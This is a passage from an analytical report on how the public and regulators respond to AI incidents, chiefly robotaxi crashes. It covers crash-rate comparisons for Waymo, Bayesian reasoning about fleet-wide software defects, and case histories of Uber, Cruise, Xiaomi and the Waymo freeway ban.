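Making the shock 99 times as likely raised the amount people would pay to avoid it by less than half. Sunstein tried to show the same thing for a real regulatory question, arsenic in drinking water, by asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either one in a million or one in 100,000. Half the students read a gruesome description of the cancer, and the rest read a plain one. With the plain description, the higher risk raised the average payment by 173 per cent, from about $71 to $194. With the gruesome one, it raised the average by 81 per cent, from about $133 to $241. Both increases are far below the tenfold increase in risk. The experiment was meant to show a difference between the two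 increases, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The arsenic experiment therefore adds little to the case that emotion causes the neglect. People handle small probabilities badly even when they are calm. In one study that Sunstein cites, participants were willing to pay the same average premium to insure against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Peter Sandman and colleagues provide better evidence for the role of emotion. They compared nuclear waste, which makes people angry, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that mostly does not. At the same level of risk, people saw the waste as much more threatening. The difference was almost as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times greater. Comparisons with everyday risks reduced the difference, but only to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold increase.

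It is hard to tell which mechanism is at work, as Sunstein admits, and people may use both. *How do people judge risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) reports evidence that some people combine the examples they can recall with their feelings about a hazard. The distinction still affects what companies should expect when they publish safety data. Sunstein cites studies in which talking about a very unlikely danger increased concern even when most of the talk was credible reassurance, apparently because it made the danger easier to picture. A robotaxi company that answers a crash with a campaign about how rare crashes are could increase concern in the same way.

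### The same crash with and without a driver

*Machines versus humans* (Liu, Du and Xu, 2019) reports five experiments in which 1,267 participants read about traffic crashes involving either a self-driving car or an ordinary one. Participants tended to judge the crash more severe when the car drove itself, whether it led to injury or death, and even when somebody else had caused it. The researchers attribute this partly to bad feelings people already had about self-driving cars. On this account, an incident has more effect where people were already uneasy.

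People sometimes judge machines less harshly than humans. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) described cases in which a car under the shared control of a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made an error, participants put more blame on whichever had made it. When both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. The public may therefore react too little to faults in cars that, unlike fully driverless ones, still have a human driver to blame.

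*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) reports a survey that asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from human drivers or self-driving cars. Respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and half wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than that of current traffic. By Waymo's own figures, its injury crash rate is between a fifth and a sixth of the human benchmark. That would roughly meet the lower standard but fall far short of the higher one, although injury crashes are only one measure of traffic risk. The survey also dates from a time when hardly anyone had ridden in a robotaxi, and opinions may have changed since.

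The Cambridge Analytica experiment showed that coverage of a scandal can change support for regulation, but it did not show whether a particular victim makes a difference. To find out, researchers would have to tell one group about a named teenager who died after months of talking to a chatbot, and tell another only the rate of such deaths. A third group could get both, which would show whether the rate makes any difference once people know the story.

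### How alarm spreads

The first three mechanisms work within one person's mind, but *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how people also influence one another. Suppose three residents say a waste dump is causing cancer. A fourth, who has no information of her own, believes them because she assumes three neighbours can't all be wrong. This is an informational cascade. A fifth has doubts but keeps quiet or agrees aloud to avoid seeming callous, which adds a reputational cascade. The next person hears worry and no doubts. Each step makes the belief easier to recall and harder to question, though nobody has learned anything new about the dump.

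Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal where a company had put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. After the canal overflowed in 1976, newspapers reported burnt children and black sludge. Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, began going door to door in 1978 and kept the story in the news, at one point by taking coffins to the state capitol. Officials with test results showing little danger gave residents the numbers without explaining what they meant. In May 1980 the *New York Times* put a leaked study of residents' chromosomes on its front page before other scientists had reviewed it, and reviewers later found it badly flawed. By the end of that year Congress had passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites. The Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting such a law since before the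 publicity began.

In 1999 Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had proved the contamination at Love Canal was ever a significant risk to anyone. That lack of proof does not show that residents were safe, and a family living beside the canal in 1978 could not have waited for the studies of the 1980s.

Their second case developed much faster. In 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded, killing all 230 people aboard, and rumours of terrorism spread. Kuran and Sunstein believe that officials privately doubted the rumours but treated them as serious in public because a denial would have looked reckless. A presidential commission proposed new security measures 45 days after its creation. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, which no airport search would have prevented. The measures may have led to deaths if they made flying inconvenient enough for some people to drive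 instead.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They may be activists, officials or companies, and their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both. Kuran and Sunstein argue that a weaker interest group can win if it chooses the right moment and the right fear. They do not deny that money and votes matter, as in the common theory that regulation tends to favour the group with more of both. By their argument, a drivers' union might prevail against one of the world's richest companies. Such campaigns can also do good when they draw attention to a real problem that the public has neglected.

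The theory is easier to illustrate than to test. Kuran and Sunstein chose their cases because they fit the theory, and its reputational part depends on private doubts that outsiders rarely see. If a legislature votes almost unanimously for a chatbot bill after a child's death, the vote doesn't show whether some members feared looking heartless in front of the parents or nearly all of them thought it was a good bill. Comparing what people say anonymously with what they say publicly would be more informative.

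### What a death count leaves out

Most of this research treats the number of deaths as the proper measure of a risk and any other measure as an error, a premise many people reject. Kuran and Sunstein themselves note that people object more to an equally dangerous risk if they did not choose it or cannot control it, if it falls on children, or if they distrust the institutions in charge. Some scholars therefore argue that the public has a "rival rationality" that experts miss because they focus on total deaths.

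Several of these features apply to AI products. Parents may reasonably demand more protection for a 13-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot than for an adult who goes climbing. Robotaxis differ from other cars more in accountability than in consent. A pedestrian has not agreed to be hit by either kind of car, but a court can send a drunk driver to prison after a fatal crash. If the car was driverless, the victim's family instead faces a company and a dispute about software.

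Sunstein accepts that such concerns can be legitimate but doubts that they explain most of the disagreement between the public and experts. He thinks neglect of probability is a large part of why people fear shark attacks or nuclear power much more than specialists do. Even if people especially object to some deaths and give them extra weight, the number of deaths still matters. Suppose that people regard a death caused by a machine as three times as bad as one caused by a human driver, and that machines cause a fifth as many deaths per mile. The machines' weighted toll per mile would still be only three fifths of the human drivers' toll. To reject the machines on these grounds, someone would have to give their victims more than five times the weight and justify doing so.

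This reply works only where someone knows the probabilities. Sunstein concedes that concentrating on the worst outcome may be sensible when nobody can assign probabilities. Waymo's crash rates are public, so people can be faulted for ignoring them. It is unfair to accuse a parent worried about a companion chatbot of the same neglect, because the parent usually has no rate to consult.

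## What one incident can and cannot show about risk

One incident is weak evidence of how often a product does harm, but it can be strong evidence that the product has a fault that needs fixing. People who miss this difference may condemn a whole fleet of cars over one crash, or dismiss a serious software fault because the average crash rate looks low.

### What reaches the news

Most people learn about AI incidents from the press. The AI Incident Database, a public, crowdsourced collection, also relies on press reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares the database's entries on self-driving vehicles with collision reports filed with the California DMV. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report a collision within ten days, so the DMV's count does not depend on press coverage.

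In the 85 months compared, the database gained between zero and four incidents a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they had no such relationship. The press-based count therefore accounts for only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the official one. Slow reporting does not explain the mismatch, since no delay of up to six months made the correlation statistically significant. The highest correlation, with a two-month delay, was 0.199.

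The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, which run from no recorded incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control. The phases based on the database matched those based on the state's reports in 15.3 per cent of months. Chance alone would have produced matches in 9.7 per cent, so they calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa is (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

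That figure is low partly because the phases could not match in 46 of the months. The database had no incidents in those months, while the state had at least one report in every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. This agreement is better than the kappa suggests, but still poor.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The press-based series includes Teslas that a human was supervising and some incidents outside California, so the two series do not cover quite the same cars. It also has only 75 incidents in more than ten years. The researchers concede that other analysts might draw the boundaries between phases differently. The paper gives its period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85, so its exact figures may be unreliable. The broad result is still believable, because a database with at most four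 incidents a month can hardly track a count that reaches 22.

Press reports did help the researchers track where companies were driving. From the database alone, they could work out when Waymo's cars first appeared in California, when Cruise joined them and when Cruise left after its October 2023 crash. They could not tell how dangerous a mile of that driving was.

Even a complete list would include many crashes where someone else hit the robotaxi, as the Los Angeles count did. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found a dozen cases where someone had run into a moving Waymo, and one where a pickup truck fell off a bridge without touching the robotaxi.

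### The best evidence on crash rates

The most useful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund. It starts with the crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires from driverless-car companies. Many describe events that no ordinary driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park.

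The three researchers removed duplicates, events on private property and cases where a person was driving, which left 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. They read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver, and Waymo had published its mileage for the period, about 50 million miles. No other company published the figures needed to calculate a comparable crash rate.

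For the human benchmark, the researchers took police-reported crashes from state databases for the same urban areas and years, and mileage from federal statistics. They excluded freeways from both the crash and mileage data because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. The table gives crashes per million miles, counting each vehicle in a crash separately.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
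|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60 to 75 per cent, the range of true values that fits the data reasonably well. Waymo's rate would still have been about 67 per cent lower if human drivers had divided their miles between the four areas as Waymo did, so the mix of cities does not explain the result.

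Austin had too few crashes to show whether Waymo's cars crash more or less often than human drivers there. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) rounds the difference to 4 per cent, but that difference rests on two Waymo crashes. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48 per cent lower than the human rate, and with one more it would have been 55 per cent higher.

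The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. If the 25 crashes are treated as a random count, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 4 to 58 per cent. The benchmark may also be too low, because it covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the denser city itself, and crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.

The study's main weakness is that it depends on judgement, because the companies write the crash descriptions and these are often vague. The researchers counted every "maybe" as a crash, which works against Waymo. However, nobody was inside the robotaxi in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the types and severity of crashes for all companies that report automated driving systems. Crashes of driverless cars were less likely to injure someone than crashes of human-driven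 ones, and Jang attributes about 42 per cent of that difference to empty cars. Empty cars affect claims about injuries much more than the 68 per cent figure, which covers crashes of every severity.

Waymo's own researchers published the largest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, of which collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. Its human benchmark also comes from police reports and state mileage data, but the researchers adjusted it more. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo used, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drove most. They also raised the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the 32 per cent that, by a federal estimate, nobody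 reports to the police.

Waymo applies the same method to its latest figures, which run to June 2026. Over 271.3 million miles, it reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. This makes sense, since careful driving can keep a car from running a red light but can't do much to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

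These adjustments matter a great deal. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of the gap, and much of the rest probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's benchmark and 76 per cent fewer by Teoh and colleagues', although the second figure rests on five crashes. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the crash list and mileage so that others can check its work. Swiss Re, an insurer that worked with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles instead of using police reports. It found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury.

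The case that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver is therefore strong, at least on surface streets in the cities studied. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so the comparison does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. It also provides no evidence about other companies' cars.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

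Fatal crashes are so rare that even a record without any is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) published an analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles. If a fleet had driven that far without a death, its true death rate might still be above zero, because it might have been lucky.

If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the probability of no deaths in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rm* is about 3. With no deaths, statisticians can rule out only rates above about 3/*m* at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 220 million miles, the limit is 3 ÷ 220 million, or about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles.

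The rate for all American traffic in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). A fleet with no deaths in 220 million miles could still be somewhat deadlier than that average. It would need about 273 million miles without a death to bring the upper limit on its death rate down to 1.10. It will need more if roads keep getting safer, about 303 million at the rate of 0.99 that NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates for the first quarter of 2026.

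The true death rate would still be uncertain after a first death. One death in 220 million miles is consistent with a rate as low as one in 9 billion miles, which would make the fleet about a hundred times safer than average American traffic, or as high as one in 40 million, which would make it more than twice as deadly.

Westword, a Denver newspaper, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo vehicles by August 2026, none of which was considered the robotaxi's fault. In January 2025, for example, a car travelling at extreme speed hit another vehicle, which then struck an empty Waymo standing in San Francisco traffic. A passenger in one of the other cars and a dog died, NBC Bay Area reported.

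Anyone who includes such crashes has to treat human drivers the same way. The federal rate counts each death once, even if several vehicles were in the crash. Teoh and colleagues' data count vehicles instead, with 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that benchmark, having no fatal crashes of any kind in 220 million miles would have shown that a fleet was better than average. Waymo's three in 271.3 million miles are weaker evidence. Human drivers would average about six over that distance, and would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time by chance. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to report on deaths separately.

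Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence on them builds up sooner. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death over the distance its cars drove, and its cars had three. Luck does not plausibly explain a gap that large. It is reasonable to expect a fleet with far fewer serious crashes to cause fewer deaths too. But this is an inference from nonfatal injuries, and it would fail if an unusual fault caused only fatal crashes.

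### When one case should change minds

A regulator may care less about the crash rate than about whether the software has a defect that affects the whole fleet. Bayes' rule is a formula for how much an incident should change the estimated odds of such a defect. The new odds equal the odds before the incident multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the incident is if the defect exists than if it does not.

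Suppose that the regulator begins with a 10 per cent belief in a defect, or odds of 1 to 9. Two invented incidents lead to very different conclusions:

- An incident ten times likelier with the defect changes the odds to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53 per cent.
- An incident only 1.2 times likelier with the defect changes the odds to 1.2 to 9, a probability of about 12 per cent.

Two incidents might injure the same number of people and get the same coverage, yet differ in what they show about risk. The severity of an injury is evidence of a defect only if a defect would make such injuries more likely. This helps explain why public anger is a poor guide to what an incident proves.

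When a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi from behind, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because this would happen just as often to a fleet without defects. The January 2026 crash near a school in Santa Monica, California, is harder to assess. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports Waymo's account that a child ran into the road directly in front of the car, which braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. On that account, even well-designed software might not have avoided the crash, so the ratio is low. It would be higher if investigators concluded that a careful driver would have been going more slowly beside a school.

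The company's account is often the only one available at first, which can distort the estimate. Jang had a language model read companies' crash descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven of them, even though Jang had told it to use only the geometry of the contact. Human readers may well make the same mistake.

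The conclusion also depends on the starting belief. Someone who trusted the company and put the chance of a defect at 1 per cent would raise it only to about 9 per cent after the same incident that took the regulator to 53 per cent. Two people can therefore disagree about a crash without either being irrational. A regulator also does not need to reach 50 per cent before acting. A 12 per cent chance of a defect that could kill people may justify an investigation, or even a pause.

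One incident also proves less about a larger fleet, because the fleet covers more miles. Suppose a type of crash happens once in 10 million miles with sound software and ten times as often with defective software. In the first million miles, the chance of seeing at least one is about 10 per cent with sound software and 63 per cent with defective software, so seeing one multiplies the odds of a defect by more than six. After 50 million miles, almost any fleet will have had at least one, so knowing that one has happened is almost no evidence of a defect. Investigators should then count the crashes, because they would expect about five with sound software and 50 with defective software. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers 50 million in about three months.

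### One fault in thousands of cars

A person who drives into a construction site has shown poor judgement, but the mistake is hardly evidence about other drivers. Robotaxis of the same generation, however, run the same software, so if one fails to recognise a closed ramp, the others may well fail there and at similar ramps in other cities.

Federal regulators already work on this assumption. After the Santa Monica crash, NHTSA (2026) opened a defect investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, although its file listed one incident and one injury. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that a June 2026 recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Such an error is hard to explain without a software fault, so the likelihood ratio is high, and it rises further when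 several cars make the same error. The incidents behind California's freeway ban in November were similar, which suggests that the company had not fully solved the problem.

Some serious faults do not appear in crash statistics. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo reported no collisions, so these events added nothing to its crash rate, but a child could have been crossing. The company issued a software recall in December 2025 and said the corrected software had reached the whole fleet by 17 November. Most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, so NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

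The fleet drove many more miles in the year after the correction, so most of the incidents could fall in that year even if the rate per mile had dropped. But the law requires every driver to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, so a correction that worked should have brought the number of incidents close to zero. Repeated failures are good evidence that the correction did not work completely, even if the rate fell.

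A fault introduced by new software also shows up slowly in crash rates, because Waymo's published figures combine all the versions it has used. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. After four weeks at 4 million miles a week, the rate for the company's whole history would have risen only to about 0.71. Waymo says it evaluates each new version separately before release, but outsiders cannot see an update's effect in the combined figure. A few unusual incidents soon after an update could be the first public sign of a fault.

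Even when cars share software, a failure can have a cause that doesn't affect the whole fleet. A damaged sensor may affect only one car, and a mistake in a map may affect only one street. One of the remote assistants whom Waymo's cars can contact for help in confusing situations may have given bad information. To distinguish these causes from a software fault, investigators can rerun the car's recorded sensor data through the same software version and see whether it repeats the error. They need the company's records for this, and often its engineers.

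## Self-driving cars: what followed each incident

Regulators usually have to respond to a crash before anyone has replayed the car's data. Between 2018 and 2026, their responses to incidents with self-driving cars ranged from no action to a statewide freeway ban, and the strictest responses did not always follow the incidents with the worst injuries.

### A death in Tempe and two bills in Congress

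On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. An Uber employee was at the wheel to take over if necessary, but was streaming a television programme on a phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The company had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, and the car avoided the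 collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere. Doug Ducey, the Arizona governor who had courted the company with a promise of few rules, suspended its permission to test in the state eight days after the crash. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December with two employees in each car, and sold its self-driving division two years later.

The suspension passes the counterfactual test because any ban on testing would have prevented Herzberg's death. A rule requiring the car's factory-installed automatic braking to stay on would probably have saved her too and let testing continue, but Arizona didn't adopt one.

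When Herzberg died, Congress was considering two bills on driverless cars. The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, and the Senate was considering its counterpart, the AV START Act. Both would have barred states from setting their own performance standards for driverless cars and let each manufacturer sell tens of thousands of vehicles that did not meet existing federal standards. The Senate never voted on its bill, and both expired in January 2019.

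People often credit the March 2018 crash with stopping the federal bills. It certainly made looser rules harder to argue for, but several Democratic senators had already objected to the Senate bill, partly because it did not protect customers' right to sue. Nobody can tell whether they would have given way without the crash. If the crash was decisive, its largest effect was to prevent a law, which a count of new rules would miss. It may also have preserved some of the state powers that California later used against Cruise and Waymo.

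### Cruise and the missing footage

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. The woman fell into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). Cruise later told federal regulators that its software had wrongly registered a collision from the side and was programmed to pull over after such a collision.

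On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits on two grounds. It concluded that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely after a crash involving a pedestrian, and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise staff had met officials the day after the crash and shown them video that, according to the DMV, ended when the car first stopped. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV heard about it from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

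Cruise disputed this. It told the news site CalMatters that it had shown the complete video several times at the meeting, but the California Highway Patrol, which had also attended, backed the DMV's account. In January 2024, a law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the whole video for regulators, that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it all, and that the employees had not described the dragging aloud. Cruise may not have edited the video, but its staff knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, and left officials to notice it.

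The DMV already had reasons to doubt the company. In August, a week after the Public Utilities Commission let it charge for rides at all hours, the DMV had told Cruise to halve its 300-car fleet while officials investigated several incidents, including a crash with a fire engine. San Francisco's city attorney was asking the commission to pause its approval. Labour leaders were protesting in Los Angeles on the day of the suspension, but according to CalMatters they were opposing Waymo's arrival, and the DMV's stated grounds did not concern jobs.

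A suspension in force on 2 October would have prevented the dragging, though not the first collision, which a human driver caused. A narrower rule requiring a robotaxi that hits a person to stay where it is until somebody has checked underneath would also have prevented the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision. A duty to disclose would not have prevented the woman's injuries, because she was hurt before there was anything to disclose, but it could help prevent similar harm in later crashes. For ten days the DMV had an incomplete account of a fault that every Cruise robotaxi on the road might have shared.

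Cruise never carried paying passengers without a driver again. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company later paid three penalties for false or incomplete reporting, not for how its car had driven: $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine after it admitted giving NHTSA a false report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. No regulator ordered the closure, but the suspension had delayed Cruise by more than a year while it was competing with Waymo, and competition had grown during that time.

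### Xiaomi and the words in the advertisements

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car from the Chinese phone maker, crashed on an expressway in Anhui province and killed three university students. Its driver-assistance system steered and controlled the speed, but the driver was supposed to watch the road. According to data Xiaomi published, the car was approaching a lane closed for roadworks at 116 kilometres per hour. The system gave a warning and began to slow the car, the driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier within two to four seconds of the warning. About eight minutes earlier, the system had warned the driver to keep hands on the wheel.

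On 16 April China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in about sixty representatives of the car industry. It told them to stop exaggerating what their systems could do, and a summary that reached the press listed "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" among the terms to avoid. Carmakers also had to stop testing unfinished features on customers and make fewer software changes to cars already sold.

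These ideas predated the crash. In February the ministry and the market regulator had issued a notice on driver-assistance systems that covered advertising and software updates, and the April meeting was about carrying it out. The sequence closely fits Kingdon's account, in which a solution is already prepared when an event makes it urgent. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s because their driver-assistance system might not recognise or warn of some hazards in time, and the ministry published a draft of mandatory safety standards for such systems.

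The advertising rule passes the counterfactual test if a plainer name would have persuaded the driver to watch the road. The earlier warning about hands on the wheel makes this plausible, but no log can prove what the driver was thinking. The recall addresses the crash more directly, since a system that recognised the closed lane sooner would have given the driver more time. The advertising rule is easier to justify as protection for other people who might believe the advertisements.

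### KitKat

KitKat, a cat, had lived for six years at Randa's Market in San Francisco, and neighbours called him the Mayor of 16th Street. Three days after he died, Waymo confirmed that its car had killed him and said he had "darted under" it as it drove away. Two witnesses told Mission Local (2025) that he had stood in front of the car for about seven seconds before going beneath it. Waymo declined to release its video.

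The difference between the two accounts matters because few drivers could have saved KitKat if he ran under a moving car, but if he stood in plain view first, a person would probably have remembered he was there and checked before pulling away. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who advises the state of California, told Mission Local that robotaxis cannot do this because they don't keep track of objects that have disappeared from view and have no sensors underneath, where dirt would soon block them. Cummings and Scott Moura, an engineer at Berkeley, both connected the incident to Cruise, whose car had failed to detect the woman it was dragging.

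This was the strongest safety argument to come out of KitKat's death, because the same gap could hide a toddler. Asked how he would vote, Mike Zeidan, the owner of Randa's, told KQED (2025) that he would vote for more sensors under the car.

The demand was different at the rally outside his shop on 4 November, where Fielder announced the resolution on county votes. Nearly 70 people came, including Teamsters officials. Other speakers talked about drivers' livelihoods and buses stuck behind Waymos. Fielder hoped the resolution would also draw attention to car dependence and to the money going to companies instead of public transport. Mourners, drivers and bus passengers could all support a county vote without agreeing on what was wrong with robotaxis.

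The proposal revived the idea behind state senator Dave Cortese's SB 915, which would have let cities and counties issue their own permits. Its supporters withdrew it in 2024 after the Assembly's transportation committee tried to remove most of its contents. Critics had warned of a patchwork of conflicting local rules. Fielder responded, KQED reported, that California has hundreds of cities but only dozens of counties. County permits would mean fewer sets of rules, but a robotaxi driving around the Bay Area would still cross several county lines. None of the experts Mission Local consulted supported the plan. Cummings called it a "bureaucratic nightmare" but thought counties should be able to ask the state to keep robotaxis out of particular areas, such as streets with many homeless encampments.

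Fielder's resolution has not led to a county vote, and in November 2026 officials elsewhere in California were still asking for the same power. It also has not led to a requirement for sensors or for a check under the car, either of which would have been more likely to save KitKat.

A Waymo had also killed a small dog in June 2023, according to Axios, but no comparable campaign followed, even though that death was more novel. KitKat, by contrast, was a local celebrity, and by the time he died the drivers' union had spent years pressing for state rules on driverless vehicles.

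### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. NHTSA recorded that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver who saw these conditions might have expected a child to run out.

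The child reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. According to the NTSB, a Waymo remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day. The incident differed from Cruise's in how the car moved after the impact and in how soon the regulator knew.

NHTSA opened its investigation five days later. The NTSB is conducting a separate investigation. It has not yet determined the probable cause, and it intends to issue safety recommendations. Neither agency restricted Waymo's service, so there is no new rule to evaluate. If investigators conclude that the car was going too fast for the conditions, an obvious response would be a lower speed limit for robotaxis near schools at drop-off time. The car was already driving slowly, at 17 miles per hour, and a lower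 limit might have reduced the force of the impact without preventing it.

### Two corrections that did not hold

A Waymo car drew federal attention in September 2025 when it passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations and the Austin school district documented 19, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

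Waymo responded with the voluntary December recall, a software change that it filed before NHTSA ordered one. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* describes how cars in Austin kept passing buses despite several attempted fixes. NHTSA's inquiry, opened in November 2026, covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal, the defect could make a car slow down or stop and then pass the bus. This suggests that the software often recognised the bus but did not make the car wait.

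Incidents in construction zones followed a similar course. In May 2026 a passenger posted a video from inside a Waymo on a Bay Area freeway, with sirens audible, and wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and swerved around trucks. The post, quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), ended by saying the cars were not ready for highways. Waymo suspended its freeway rides that month. NHTSA counted 13 cases of cars entering construction zones in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). In June the company recalled 3,871 robotaxis, and at the end of July it prepared to return them to Bay Area freeways with new software.

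About three months later, on 5 November, three Waymos entered the closure near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo tried to pass the Highway Patrol on Interstate 280, and Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it. The DMV imposed the freeway ban on 11 November.

The DMV based its finding of an "imminent hazard" on the construction zones, where people were working, and pointed to similar incidents on 18 May, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The widely shared video may have hastened the decision. The DMV had left the matter to Waymo in the spring and stepped in after the company's correction failed. The ban covers only the roads where the fault appeared. Waymo may still carry passengers on surface streets and test on freeways with a specialist in the car.

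As of mid-November the ban was in force and had no end date. Waymo must prove it has corrected the fault, and Paoletto reports that the proof must cover emergency scenes and other complex road conditions as well as construction zones.

The counterfactual test normally requires some imagination, because the rule did not exist when the incident happened. Here, incidents of the same kind happened after both recalls were complete. The corrections did not prevent those incidents, though they may have prevented others that nobody recorded.

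### Gridlock and requests to the state

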